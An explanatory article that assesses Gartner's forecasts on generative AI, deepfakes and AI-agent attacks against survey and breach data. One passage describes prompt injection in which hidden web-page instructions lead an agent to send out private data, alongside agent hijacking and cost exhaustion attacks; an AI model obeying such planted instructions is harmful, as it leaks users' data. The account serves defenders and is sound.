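# Gartner's cybersecurity predictions about generative AI, deepfakes and AI-driven attacks

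## What has Gartner predicted, and what kind of statement is a Gartner prediction?

Gartner is a research and advisory company based in Stamford, Connecticut, that sells executives advice on technology and business. It regularly publishes dated, numerical forecasts about cybersecurity, and many recent ones concern generative AI (GenAI), which produces text, images, sound, video or code. Three are especially well known. Gartner forecast that by 2026 deepfakes (AI-generated or AI-altered images, voices or videos that pass for a real person) would lead 30% of enterprises to stop trusting face-based identity checks used alone. It also forecast that by 2027 generative AI would play a part in 17% of cyberattacks, and that by the same year AI agents, which use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks on their own, would halve the time attackers need to exploit exposed accounts.

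### Who pays Gartner, and where the forecasts appear

Gartner's *2025 Annual Report* lists revenue of $6.5 billion, including about $5.1 billion from subscriptions to its research and its analysts' advice, $645 million from conferences and $552 million from consulting. The subscribers are more than 13,000 enterprises, some of which buy technology and some of which sell it. Gartner's *Independence and Objectivity* attributes the "vast majority" of the company's revenue to the buyers, while vendors pay for market research and for exhibit space at conferences. Vendors are still a large enough group that finance chief Craig Safian gave investors a separate growth figure for their contracts, which rose by a mid-single-digit percentage (S&P Global Market Intelligence, *FQ4 2025 Earnings Call Transcripts*, 2026).

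Gartner's ombuds office, which investigates complaints about the research, says vendors cannot buy coverage or influence over it. Client demand does affect which subjects Gartner covers. The annual report describes a neural network that analyses clients' searches and questions, after which analysts "write to those priorities". So a rise in the number of Gartner forecasts about AI attacks is evidence that clients are worried about them, but only weak evidence that the attacks have become more common.

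Gartner publishes its forecasts in client-only reports with titles that begin "Predicts" and in press releases, and presents them at its Security & Risk Management Summits, conferences for chief information security officers (CISOs, the executives responsible for an organisation's cybersecurity) and their staff. The same forecast often appears in all three. At the Sydney summit in March, Gartner (2026) predicted that through 2030 a third of all IT work would be spent on "AI data debt", the backlog of badly secured and disorganised data that companies must clean up before AI can safely use it. A download page for Gartner's *Predicts 2026* lists that prediction among the report's "four critical strategic planning assumptions".

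### The strategic planning assumption

That last phrase is Gartner's name for a short, dated position meant to inform clients' plans. Gartner (2024) used it in March 2024, when it published eight cybersecurity predictions and recommended that security leaders build them into their strategies for the next two years. The phrase implies a lower standard than "prediction" does, because an assumption can be reasonable to plan around even if it turns out to be false. But Gartner also puts "predicts" in its headlines, and most readers will take the number as a forecast that can be judged true or false once the date has come.

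Gartner's ombuds office describes how the company develops its positions in general. The team that covers a topic develops the position together, other analysts review it, and management must review it before publication. The stated purpose is to expose inconsistencies in method, data collection and conclusions. This internal review can catch a bad argument, but it can't supply observations from 2028, so every prediction rests partly on judgment. Gartner's *Research Methodologies* covers the company's better-known products, such as the Magic Quadrant (a comparison of competing vendors), but doesn't cover strategic planning assumptions.

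In *Top Strategic Predictions for 2019 and Beyond*, Gartner's Plummer, Brethenoux and colleagues told clients to use the company's predictions as planning assumptions and to watch for "near-term flags" that show whether a prediction is on course. They also told clients to treat predictions with distant dates as less likely to come true than those with near ones, but gave no numerical probabilities.

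None of the public security forecasts in the table below comes with a probability either. "40% fewer incidents" is the size of the predicted effect, not the probability that it will occur. A planner cannot tell whether Gartner thinks a given forecast is nearly certain or only slightly more likely than not.

Data are almost as scarce. Two forecasts from April 2026 are a partial exception, because Gartner (2026) gave baselines for them. It reported that 9% of enterprise GenAI applications had at least five minor security incidents in 2025, and 3% had at least one major incident. Gartner did not name the survey or count behind these figures, or define "minor" and "major". Still, the baselines show that Gartner expects the first share to nearly triple by 2028 and the second to grow fivefold by 2029.

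Gartner's market forecasts are a different product from its predictions. In August, Gartner (2026) projected that sales in the market for securing AI would reach $4.8 billion in 2027. Gartner also publishes market-share data for technology providers, and someone can presumably compare the projection with a later market estimate. The releases don't include a similar running count of employee mistakes or AI-related breaches.

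### The forecasts from 2024 to 2026

Besides its three famous predictions, Gartner published at least sixteen dated forecasts on AI and security on its public pages in these years. The latest is among the general technology predictions that Gartner (2026) released in September. Two others come from the June summit in Maryland, where Gartner (2026) set out priorities for CISOs. One, about false alarms, appears on an undated Gartner download page. Each due date is given in Gartner's own words.

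| Issued | Due | Forecast | Analyst quoted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gartner, March 18, 2024 | By 2026 | 40% fewer employee-driven incidents at enterprises that combine GenAI with an integrated platform in security behaviour programmes | Deepti Gopal |
| Gartner, March 18, 2024 | By 2028 | GenAI removes the need for specialised education from 50% of entry-level security jobs | Deepti Gopal |
| Gartner, March 18, 2024 | By 2028 | Enterprise spending against malinformation passes $30 billion, taking 10% of marketing and security budgets | Deepti Gopal |
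| Gartner (2025), February 17, 2025 | By 2027 | Improper use of GenAI across borders causes more than 40% of AI-related data breaches | Joerg Fritsch |
| Gartner, February 17, 2025 | By 2026 | Enterprises with AI trust, risk and security controls consume at least 50% less inaccurate or illegitimate information | Joerg Fritsch |
| Gartner, undated | Through 2027 | Abuses of task-driven AI agents cost "4x higher" than abuses of multi-agent systems | None |
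| Gartner, March 17, 2026 | By 2028 | 50% of incident response effort goes to incidents involving custom-built AI applications | Christopher Mixter |
| Gartner, March 17, 2026 | By 2028 | More than 50% of enterprises use AI security platforms | Christopher Mixter |
| Gartner, March 17, 2026 | Through 2030 | 33% of IT work goes on AI data debt | Christopher Mixter |
| Gartner, March 17, 2026 | Through 2027 | Manual AI compliance work exposes 75% of regulated organisations to fines above 5% of global revenue | Christopher Mixter |
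| Gartner, April 9, 2026 | By 2028 | 25% of enterprise GenAI applications have at least five minor security incidents a year | Aaron Lord |
| Gartner, April 9, 2026 | By 2029 | 15% of enterprise GenAI applications have at least one major security incident a year | Aaron Lord |
| Gartner, June 1, 2026 | By 2028 | 25% of breaches come through AI agents | Leigh McMullen |
| Gartner, June 1, 2026 | By 2028 | 30% fewer incidents need human handling where security operations centres use AI effectively | Leigh McMullen |
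| Gartner, September 2026 | By 2030 | 80% of organisations with public-facing AI have suffered a cost exhaustion attack | Daryl Plummer |
| Gartner, undated | By 2027 | GenAI contributes to a 30% cut in false positives in application security testing and threat detection | None |

Only three of the eight predictions from March 2024 mention AI. The other five concern the organisation of security work:

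- 75% of organisations leaving older and unmanaged systems out of "zero trust" strategies, which give each user and device only the access it needs;
- two-thirds of the 100 largest global companies insuring their security leaders against personal liability;
- 40% of the managers who run access systems taking charge of breaches in those systems;
- 70% of organisations merging data-loss controls with the monitoring of insiders;
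- 30% of security departments redesigning application security so that non-specialists can run it.

The opening paragraph of the same release puts the cost of battling malinformation at more than $500 billion, while the prediction itself puts enterprise spending at $30 billion. The larger figure may include damage as well as spending, but Gartner did not explain the discrepancy.

The mechanisms behind the 2026 forecasts are more specific than the numbers. Lord's two forecasts concern the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting AI applications to data and tools, whose designers put ease of use ahead of security. He warned against any setup in which one agent can read sensitive data, take in untrusted content and communicate with the outside. An attacker can then hide instructions in a web page that make the agent send out the private data when it reads them. McMullen's forecast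 about breaches concerns the accounts and permissions that companies give to software. An intruder who gains control of an agent with overly broad permissions can use all of them. In a cost exhaustion attack, the attacker makes a company's public chatbot do so much work that the computing bill harms the company, without stealing anything.

The February 2025 forecast is about misuse of GenAI by a company's own staff. An employee pastes confidential material into a GenAI tool, or into an ordinary office product to which the vendor has quietly added GenAI, and the text travels to servers in another country. Gartner reasons that companies adopted these tools faster than they wrote rules for them, and that the computing power is concentrated in a few places. This plausibly explains how data crosses borders, but it is less clear that it supports the figure of "more than 40%". Checking that figure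 would require a count of all AI-related data breaches in the world and a rule for what counts as one. If a transfer that violates a data-localisation law counts as a breach even when no outsider sees the data, the forecast could come true very easily; otherwise it looks demanding. The same release also predicts that by 2027 all national AI laws will require AI governance, which is much simpler to check. Given a definition of "governance", one law without it would make that forecast false.

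### One forecast taken apart

The prediction in the first row of the table leaves a lot unspecified. Gartner predicted that by 2026, enterprises combining GenAI with an "integrated platforms-based architecture" in their security behaviour and culture programmes would experience 40% fewer employee-driven cybersecurity incidents. Such programmes try to change what employees do, for instance when an email asks for a password. Many employee-driven incidents begin with social engineering, in which an attacker deceives someone into giving away access, information or money.

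The forecast covers only enterprises that both use GenAI in the programme and run it on an integrated platform. Gartner defined neither condition in the release, so it is unclear whether the forecast covers a company whose training supplier uses a chatbot to draft its quizzes.

Gartner did not say whether "40% fewer" incidents means fewer than the same companies had before or fewer than other companies have. In an invented example, every company had 100 incidents per 10,000 employees in 2023. If the companies in Gartner's group have 60 by the due date and the rest have 75, the group is 40% below its own past but only 20% below its peers. If attackers improve, and the group has 120 while the rest have 200, the group is 40% below its peers but 20% above its own past. In each case, the forecast is true on one reading and false on the other. Gartner also gave no margin, so it is unclear whether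 the forecast would count as correct if the difference were 35%.

Incident counts can be misleading. A good programme teaches people to report their mistakes, so reported incidents may rise even as harmful ones fall.

In Gartner's explanation, GenAI reduces incidents by tailoring training material to each employee, which makes employees more likely to adopt safer habits. But companies that buy such systems early probably have more money and better security to begin with. Fewer incidents at those companies would satisfy the wording of the forecast but show little about GenAI's effect.

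To determine whether the forecast came true, someone would need to know when each enterprise in a sample adopted both components, its incidents per employee before and after adoption under one shared definition, and the same counts for similar enterprises that did not adopt them. The best evidence that the system caused any change would come from companies that introduced it in randomly chosen departments first. Gartner's release doesn't mention any such dataset or a plan to collect one.

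"By 2026" can mean before 2026 begins or before it ends, which gives a forecast made in March 2024 either 21 or 33 months to come true. Gartner's own usage somewhat favours the earlier date. Two other predictions in the March 2024 list begin "Through 2026", which clearly includes the whole year, and the September 2026 list has "By the end of 2030" directly above "By 2030", which suggests that the two phrases mean different things. But Lord's forecast for 2028 supports the later date. It is an annual rate with a 2025 baseline, so the natural comparison is the full year 2028, which nobody can count until it is over.

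Journalists do not always preserve the wording of Gartner's deadlines. Kobie (2026), in *Gartner*, a report for the news site IT Pro, changed "by the end of 2030" to "by 2030". The report's headline referred to the next three years, although the end of 2030 was more than four years away.

As of early December 2026, the 40% forecast was due eleven months ago on the first reading and is due in just under four weeks on the second. The forecast about deepfakes and face-based identity checks has the same ambiguous deadline.

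## Did deepfakes make companies distrust face-based identity checks by 2026?

On February 1, 2024, Gartner (2024) predicted that by 2026 deepfake attacks on face biometrics would lead 30% of enterprises to "no longer consider such identity verification and authentication solutions to be reliable in isolation". Face biometrics are measurements of a face that software uses to recognise a person. Companies use them to check that a new user is who they claim to be (identity verification) and that a returning user is the account's owner (authentication).

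The prediction is about what enterprises believe, not how many of them attackers breach. A bank counts towards the 30% only if its managers have stopped trusting face checks used alone, whether or not it has ever lost money to a deepfake. The words "in isolation" also make the prediction easier to fulfil, because a company that is happy with its face check still counts if it wants other evidence as well.

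The words "no longer" make the forecast harder to meet, because they imply that a company once trusted a face check by itself and then stopped. Gartner attributed the change to deepfakes. But its release gives no figure for how many enterprises already distrusted face checks in February 2024, so the share might already have been close to 30%. Akif Khan, the Gartner analyst quoted in the release, was more tentative than the headline, saying organisations "may begin to question" these systems, because they can't tell a live person's face from a deepfake.

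### How a remote face check works

A person who opens a bank account on a phone usually photographs a passport or driving licence first, then takes a selfie or a short video. Software inspects the document photo for signs of forgery, compares the face in it with the selfie or video, and checks whether a live person is in front of the camera. When the customer returns, the software can skip the document and compare a new selfie with the one from enrolment.

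A good deepfake of the right person will pass the comparison because the two faces look alike, so only the test for a live person can stop it.

In a presentation attack, the attacker shows a real camera a fake, such as a mask, a printed photo or a video on a screen. Presentation attack detection (PAD) checks for traces of that object, such as the flatness of paper or the edge of a mask. In an injection attack, the attacker bypasses the camera and feeds fake images into the data stream, often through a virtual camera or a smartphone emulator, according to ID Tech Wire's *New standard introduced for assessing biometric injection attacks*. PAD alone can miss this because the images contain no paper, mask or screen.

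Better PAD may even have encouraged injection. Kévin Carta, who directs the testing company CLR Labs, argued in a talk covered in Biometric Update's *Vote begins on biometric injection attack standard* that the best systems easily recognise a fake on a screen, which gives attackers a reason to bypass the camera. Injection is also easier to repeat. According to experts quoted in Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments*, a presentation attack generally takes manual work each time, while an attacker who has found a way to inject images can do it in volume.

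Injection attack detection (IAD) examines how the images reached the software. Khan's *Deepfakes, cyber-security and identity management* lists two methods that fit this approach: checking a file's metadata for inconsistencies and checking whether an emulator is standing in for a phone. Image inspection looks for signs of AI generation in the picture. Device and behavioural signals don't depend on the face. If thirty applications under thirty names come from one phone, or an applicant moves through the form in an odd way, the company has grounds for suspicion even when every face looks perfect.

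Gartner has changed how it ranks these defences. In 2024 it recommended PAD, IAD and image inspection together, with device and behavioural signals as a further step. In June 2026 it listed deepfakes among four threats where attackers have a significant advantage. It told companies to protect identity verification with PAD, IAD and contextual signals, and said deepfake detection alone was not enough (Gartner, 2026). *Deepfake Identity Threats*, a page by the biometrics vendor Daon, summarises the reasoning in a May 2026 Gartner report. Buyers can't compare vendors' accuracy claims because no standard test exists for recognising AI-generated images, and deepfake generators are improving faster than detectors. Gartner therefore treats detecting the fake itself as the last line of defence.

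### Standards for injection attacks

In 2024, Khan said one reason for distrust was that the standards and tests for presentation attack detection (PAD) did not cover injection attacks that use deepfakes. The main international standard, ISO/IEC 30107-3, deals with fakes presented to a sensor, and no equivalent existed for injection.

That changed in November 2024, when the European Committee for Standardization (CEN) published a technical specification, CEN/TS 18099, according to the catalogue entry for CEN's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2024). It leaves the testing of presentation attacks to the ISO standard, so a vendor that wants independent evidence on both kinds of attack needs two sets of tests. Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026) reports that the testing laboratory iBeta began offering tests against the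 European specification in June 2026, and that an international counterpart still in development, ISO/IEC 25456, is due for publication in 2027. According to the same article, a separate European standard for identity proofing, ETSI 119 461, already makes injection attack detection testing mandatory.

By 2026 a careful buyer could ask for a certificate that did not exist when Gartner made the forecast. Daon says that relatively few vendors have completed the European tests, and that Gartner recommends buying only from vendors that have completed them or have a credible, contracted date for doing so. Buyers who learn about injection attacks may lose trust in face checks, but a certificate may persuade some of them to trust a particular product again.

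Gartner's other evidence was a 200% rise in injection attacks in 2023. Its release attributes the number to "Gartner research", and iTnews' *Traditional identity verification unusable by 2026* attributes it to the client report behind the forecast, *Predicts 2024: AI & Cybersecurity*. The release doesn't identify the underlying data or give the number of attacks, so this tripling could be from 10 to 30 or from 10,000 to 30,000. Gartner also said that presentation attacks were still the most common kind.

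### What Gartner's surveys measured

Gartner has since surveyed security leaders about deepfakes two years in a row. From March to May 2025, Gartner (2025) surveyed 302 cybersecurity leaders in North America, Asia-Pacific, Europe, the Middle East and Africa, and reported that 62% of their organisations had experienced a deepfake attack in the previous 12 months. This total combines social engineering of employees with attacks on automated checks. ITPro's *Generative AI attacks are accelerating at an alarming rate* gives the breakdown.

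The second survey ran from March to May 2026. Poireault (2026), in *CISOs Must Update Incident Response Playbooks for Multimodal Deepfakes*, reports its 297 respondents' answers about calls with employees.

| Deepfake incident in the previous 12 months | 2025 survey | 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Any deepfake attack | 62% | Not reported |
| Audio call with an employee | 44% | 41% |
| Video call with an employee | 36% | 36% |
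| Attack on automated voice recognition | 32% | Not reported |
| Attack on face biometrics or identity verification | 30% | Not reported |

These numbers vary slightly between publications. Gartner's *Why CIOs Can't Ignore the Rising Tide of Deepfake Attacks* (2025) gives 43% for audio and 37% for video from the 2025 survey. Ucar's *Deepfake Statistics 2026*, citing a Gartner report for clients, gives 35% for video in 2026. Rounding might explain differences of one point, which are much smaller than the sampling error anyway.

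If the 302 respondents were a random sample, the 95% margin of error on the 44% would be

1.96 × √(0.44 × 0.56 / 302) ≈ 0.056,

or about 5.6 percentage points either way. The margin on the 41% from 2026 is almost the same. The margin on the difference between two independent surveys is larger, because both contribute error: √(5.6² + 5.6²) ≈ 7.9 points. The measured fall of 3 points is thus compatible with anything from a fall of about 11 points to a rise of about 5. For video calls the measured change is zero, with a margin of nearly 8 points. The surveys don't show that deepfake calls became rarer, more common or stayed level.

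The real uncertainty is greater, because the respondents changed and nothing suggests that the samples were random. Gartner described the first group as cybersecurity leaders, while *Social engineering with deepfakes on the rise* (Gibson, 2026) describes the second as senior leaders at the level of "CISO or equivalent". A CISO may hear only about the incidents that staff considered worth escalating, or may hear about more incidents than a manager in one department does. Both groups could report only the deepfakes that someone noticed or suspected. The threshold was also low, since Gartner (2025) rephrased the 62% at its London summit that year as organisations with "at least one minor incident".

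The last row is the most relevant to the forecast. In 2025, 30% of respondents reported deepfakes used against face biometrics or identity verification, with a margin of about 5 points. This figure measures reported attacks, so it isn't directly comparable to the forecast's 30%, which is about companies losing trust in these checks. A company might trust its system more after it blocks every fake, or might lose trust after reading about an attack on another company.

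Other surveys also don't show whether companies distrust face checks. *Deepfakes Are Becoming a Costly Reality for Businesses, Report Warns* (Palmer, 2026) describes a survey in which three quarters of cybersecurity leaders reported a suspected deepfake incident, and a quarter of the victims had lost more than $1 million. GetReal Security, which sells protection against deepfakes, found that 45% of organisations encounter deepfakes or impersonation attempts frequently, according to Biometric Update's *Deepfake wave breaking the digital dam orgs are busy building defenses*. Both surveys measured exposure to deepfakes. In a 2024 Gartner survey of 456 chief executives and other senior executives, 62% expected deepfakes to cause at least some costs and complications within three years. Those costs could come from fake phone calls, however, so the result doesn't show what the executives thought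 of face checks.

Identity companies see the attacks more directly. Ucar cites two verification vendors, Entrust and Sumsub. Entrust reported that deepfakes made up one in five biometric fraud attempts over a year. Sumsub analysed more than 4 million fraud attempts and found that the overall rate of identity fraud fell from 2.6% in 2024 to 2.2% in 2025, while the share of sophisticated, multi-step fraud rose from 10% to 28%. If those numbers are roughly right, face checks are up against a more sophisticated mix of attacks, but not large numbers of successful ones. However, the data comes from the vendors' own customers and includes only the fraud the vendors caught.

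### Frauds that deceived people

The best-known deepfake losses involved no automated face check. In September 2026, Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* reported that fraudsters had stolen €95 million from Fideuram, the private banking arm of Intesa Sanpaolo. The fraud began in February, when Fideuram's chairman received a WhatsApp message that seemed to come from Intesa's chief executive and asked for urgent help with a transaction abroad. A caller then confirmed the request using an AI clone of the voice of a senior partner at a well-known law firm. The chairman told his finance department to make the transfers, mostly to accounts in China and Hong Kong.

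Fideuram noticed irregularities quickly, and authorities in several countries helped recover about €53 million. About €36 million was still missing. The two amounts fall about €6 million short of the total, without explanation in the story. The account is based on two unnamed sources, and both banks declined to comment.

The engineering firm Arup lost about $25 million in Hong Kong in January 2024, in a case Ucar also describes. The attackers impersonated executives in a video conference, and 15 payments followed. They used the fake faces to persuade an employee rather than to pass a biometric test.

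These cases can still reduce trust in face checks, because a manager who reads about Arup may conclude that no face on a screen is good evidence. But they provide little information about how well the software resists attack. Frauds against automated checks probably also get less news coverage, since a fraudulent account with a modest loss is not very newsworthy.

Khan considers employees the harder problem. He told Infosecurity Magazine (*Deepfake Attacks Hit Two-Thirds of Businesses*, 2025) that companies can't rely on automated defences when a deepfake reaches a person directly, and recommended putting authorisation inside the payment software. If a finance chief phones to request a transfer, an employee can set it up, but the finance chief must log in to approve it, which stops an impostor who has the voice but not the login. This would have helped Fideuram only if the person the fraudsters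 impersonated had to approve the transfer. The real chairman believed the request, so his own approval would have let the money through.

### Two later forecasts about deepfakes

In March 2025, Gartner (2025) predicted that by 2028, 40% of social engineering attacks would target executives "as well as the broader workforce". It acknowledged that only a few high-profile deepfake cases had come to light at the time. The Fideuram fraud is the kind of case Gartner had in mind, but one case can't show what share of all attacks are like it.

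The wording is also hard to apply. It could mean that 40% of attacks will each target both executives and ordinary employees, or that 40% will target executives and the rest will target everyone else. Gartner gave no baseline for either reading. The result also depends on what counts as one attack. A phishing email sent to all 5,000 people at a company reaches its executives too, so an analyst could count it as one attack on both groups or as 5,000 attacks, mostly on ordinary staff. The forecast could already be true under the first method and far from true under the second.

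In May 2026, Gartner (2026) also predicted that 40% of government organisations would have dedicated "TrustOps" functions by 2028 to counter deepfake impersonation and disinformation sold as a service. Gartner advises these organisations to set up a council from their technology, legal, communications and personnel departments, require several approvers for risky processes such as payments, and write procedures for testing suspicious recordings. In the longer term, they could adopt C2PA, a protocol that attaches tamper-proof information about origin to official images and videos.

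This is easier to check than a share of all attacks, because a researcher can ask a sample of agencies whether they have such a function. But the answers could mislead, because an agency might do everything on Gartner's list through its existing security and press offices without calling it TrustOps, or might adopt the name just by renaming a committee. Gartner had already forecast in 2025 that half of all enterprises would invest in disinformation security products or services and TrustOps strategies by 2027, up from less than 5%. That forecast at least has a baseline, although buying a product is a much weaker commitment than creating a department.

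Daniel Nieto, the analyst quoted in the government release, warned that deepfakes could push public services back to paper and face-to-face appointments. That would reflect much stronger distrust than the 30% forecast requires.

### Was the 30% forecast right?

The argument behind the forecast has held up fairly well. The standards had a real gap around injection attacks, which standards bodies have since worked to close, and nearly a third of the security leaders in Gartner's 2025 survey reported deepfakes aimed at face checks or identity verification. It is much less clear what enterprises concluded from this.

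Gartner seems to have replaced its 30% forecast with a larger one. Ucar, whose company Keepnet sells training against deepfakes, quotes a planning assumption from a May 2026 Gartner report that by 2027, 40% of enterprises may no longer consider face-based identity verification enough on its own. This could mean that Gartner believes the 30% has been reached and expects the share to grow. But the 40% is also a forecast, and Ucar lists the old one without saying whether it came true.

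Gartner's advice to combine face checks with other signals also makes the prediction harder to test. A client that accepts this advice has, almost by definition, stopped considering face checks reliable on their own. Some of the 30% may therefore have followed Gartner's advice rather than suffered from deepfakes.

The forecast is probably true on a loose reading, which counts any enterprise that wants evidence besides the face check. Asking for more than one kind of evidence is ordinary security practice, so this may well have been true already in February 2024. On the strict reading, deepfakes must have changed the minds of 30% of enterprises. Establishing that would require asking a representative sample whether they would accept a face check as the only evidence of identity, whether they would have accepted it in early 2024, and what changed their minds. Attack counts don't provide this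 information, so the forecast remains unresolved on the strict reading.

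## How many cyberattacks involve generative AI, and do AI agents speed up account takeover?

On August 28, 2024, Gartner (2024) predicted that by 2027, 17% of cyberattacks would involve generative AI. The prediction takes up half a sentence in a press release about security spending. Gartner didn't define "involve" or give the share for 2024. The 17% is a share of "total cyberattacks" in the subheading but of "total cyberattacks/data leaks" in the text.

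The only reason Gartner gave for its forecast was that attackers were using large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots) for large-scale social engineering. That suggests an attack counts if AI wrote the message that deceived the victim. A stricter definition might include only attacks in which AI wrote the malware. Suppose that of 100 incidents, 5 use AI-written malware and another 40 begin with a message that AI drafted. The share is 5% under the strict definition, which would make the forecast far too high, and 45% under the loose one, which would make it far too low. If any use of a chatbot by the attacker counted, such as asking what an error message means, the share could be close to 100%.

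Including "data leaks" widens the category further, because a leak doesn't need an attacker. It would also count employees' pasting of confidential material into GenAI tools, the subject of Gartner's February 2025 forecast. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, the telecoms company's annual study of security incidents, ranks unauthorised AI use third among the non-malicious insider actions in its data-loss records, and its share was four times that of the year before. Enough such leaks could push the total above 17% even if no criminal used AI.

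The share of attacks that involve AI also depends on whether the total counts incidents or breaches. Verizon defines an incident as any event that compromises the integrity, confidentiality or availability of information, and a breach as an incident in which data is confirmed to have been disclosed to an unauthorised party. Its report covers more than 31,000 incidents, including more than 22,000 breaches. If attackers had used AI in 4,400 of those breaches and in no other incident, the share would be about 20% of breaches but only 14% of incidents.

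### What the available counts measure

Verizon's summary doesn't give the share of breaches in which attackers used AI, though its records would be a good source for that figure because almost a hundred organisations contribute cases and Verizon classifies them all under one scheme. The summary does report that the median attacker who used AI sought help with 15 documented techniques. In the median case of AI-assisted malware, 55 known examples of malware already performed the same function, and less than 2.5% of the AI-assisted malware observations involved techniques with one known example or none. *Reading the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Munera, 2026) quotes Verizon's conclusion that AI's main impact is "currently operational", meaning that it automates and scales up attacks that defenders already know how to detect.

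Those findings draw on data from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of the account holders, 69% had sought help developing tools, mostly malware. Only 6.5% had used AI for lateral movement, or spreading from one compromised computer to others on the same network. The share of accounts that Anthropic rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second, although better detection may explain some of the rise.

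This data can't show what share of attacks involve AI, because the sample includes only accounts that used AI and leaves out attackers who didn't use Claude. Similarly, theCUBE Research says phishing made up 44% of the AI-assisted techniques for initial access in Verizon's report, but that doesn't mean AI helped with 44% of phishing.

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, and 22,364 of them, or 2.2%, mentioned AI, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). The complaints that mentioned AI accounted for $893 million of the $20.9 billion in reported losses, or 4.3%. The share varies a lot by type of crime.

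| Type of crime | Complaints in 2025 | Complaints mentioning AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 72,984 | 4,356 | 6.0% |
| Malware | 893 | 42 | 4.7% |
| Employment fraud | 24,688 | 691 | 2.8% |
| Data breach | 3,963 | 60 | 1.5% |
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | 135 | 0.5% |
| Ransomware | 3,611 | 16 | 0.4% |
| Phishing and spoofing | 191,561 | 803 | 0.4% |

These shares probably depend more on what victims can notice than on what attackers do. Drafting phishing messages is one of the easiest uses of a chatbot, yet phishing is at the bottom of the table. Someone who lost money after watching a fake video of a celebrity may work out that AI made it, but the recipient of a well-written email cannot tell whether AI wrote it. The FBI says that many victims of investment scams don't realise how far AI may be involved. Some complainants presumably blame AI wrongly, but the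 2.2% is much more likely to be too low than too high.

Trained analysts are sometimes better at detecting AI use. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described the first case the group had found of criminals with a zero-day exploit (an attack on a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about) that AI had probably helped to develop. The evidence was the code's style: long explanatory comments, textbook formatting and a made-up severity score. An attacker can remove most of that evidence by tidying up the code. The report also says that attackers mostly use LLMs for research and troubleshooting, as other people do, and this leaves no trace on the victim's systems. By September, Google's researchers were willing to assume that every attacker uses AI in some way, according to *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* (Woollacott,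 2026).

Even if that is right, a criminal group could use AI in only one operation out of ten. But the 17% forecast has very probably come true already if it includes attacks where AI helped only with drafting or research. If AI must have written the malware or carried out part of the attack, these counts can't show whether the forecast has come true. The deadline is as unclear as the other "by" dates, and falls either in just under four weeks or in almost thirteen months.

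### Will AI agents halve the time it takes to exploit an exposed account?

In March 2025, Gartner predicted that by 2027 AI agents would halve the time it takes to "exploit account exposures". An exposure might be a leaked password, or a login page that asks only for a password. The danger is account takeover, in which an attacker gains control of someone else's account.

The attacker first obtains credentials through a data breach, malware, phishing or another form of social engineering. Bots then try them on many services, because people reuse passwords. If a service asks for a second proof of identity, such as a code sent by text message, the attacker must get that too, often by persuading the account's owner to read it out. The attacker can then use the account, for instance to move money or lock the owner out.

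Bots already automate login attempts. Gartner expects AI agents to automate more of the other steps, from social engineering with deepfake voices to end-to-end credential abuse. This is plausible because an ordinary bot follows a fixed script and fails when a login page changes, while an agent could read the new page, detect that a code is required and phone the account owner to get it.

The forecast has no baseline, however. Gartner didn't say how long an attack took in 2025, which stages it was timing, or whether the 50% refers to an average. If the stages that AI speeds up take a share *s* of the total time, and AI makes them *k* times faster, the share of the total time saved is

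*s* × (1 − 1/*k*).

Suppose these stages take 40% of the time. Making them twice as fast saves 20% of the total, and making them ten times as fast saves 36%. Even if AI did them instantly, it would save only 40%. To halve the total, AI must speed up stages that take more than half of it, or double the speed of everything. (Computer scientists know this limit as Amdahl's law.)

How much an AI agent speeds up account takeover depends on where the measurement starts. In another invented case, a stolen password sits in a criminal's database for 28 days, and the attack then takes two days. An agent that halves the attack time saves one day out of 30, or about 3%, measured from the password leak, but 50% measured from the first login attempt. An agent that searched the database as soon as the criminal obtained it would save much more time measured from the leak, but none measured from the first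 login attempt.

Published attack times don't cover the interval from an exposed account to its takeover. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) reported in May 2026 that attackers were using AI to cut the time to exploit known software flaws from months to hours. Coker (2026), in *Microsoft*, reports Microsoft's finding that AI has cut attack time after the initial compromise to minutes. Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report* (2026) also says AI has compressed "the security cycle" from days to minutes. These reductions are far larger than the 50% Gartner forecasts, but Verizon's figure is about getting in through faulty software, and the one Coker reports starts after the attacker is inside. They still make Gartner's forecast more believable, since the same models can also be used to attack accounts.

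The FBI received about 4,700 complaints of account takeover in 2025, with losses of $359.7 million, or roughly $76,500 per complaint. Alongside these figures, it warned about criminals who pose as a bank's support staff, and Gartner expects AI agents to take over this kind of conversation. The figures don't show how long the attacks took.

Verizon's data on defenders may matter more. Verizon found that it took almost eight months to fix half of the weak passwords and permission errors in the cloud accounts of companies' suppliers. When weaknesses remain that long, it makes little difference whether an attacker needs four days or two.

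Gartner's advice is therefore sound whether or not its forecast proves correct. It told security leaders to move faster towards passwordless, phishing-resistant multifactor authentication (MFA, which requires more than one proof of identity), and to encourage customers to replace passwords with passkeys that work across their devices. A passkey is a pair of cryptographic keys. The private key stays with the user, and the service stores only the public one. At login, the user's device signs a new challenge from the service, but only for the service's real web address, so a fake site can't collect anything it can reuse. A thief who copies the service's database can't use the public keys to log in.

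Passkeys don't stop attacks that bypass the normal login, and AI could speed up such attacks. Munera describes attackers who phone a company's help desk and persuade staff to reset an employee's MFA. The exploit that Google found in May bypassed the second login check in a popular administration tool, although the attacker still needed a valid username and password.

### What models can do and what attackers do with them

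On December 1, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that the two OpenAI models had compromised its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. The institute had hardened the network and planted no deliberate way in, and an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never compromised it. But the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, no defenders were responding, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start.

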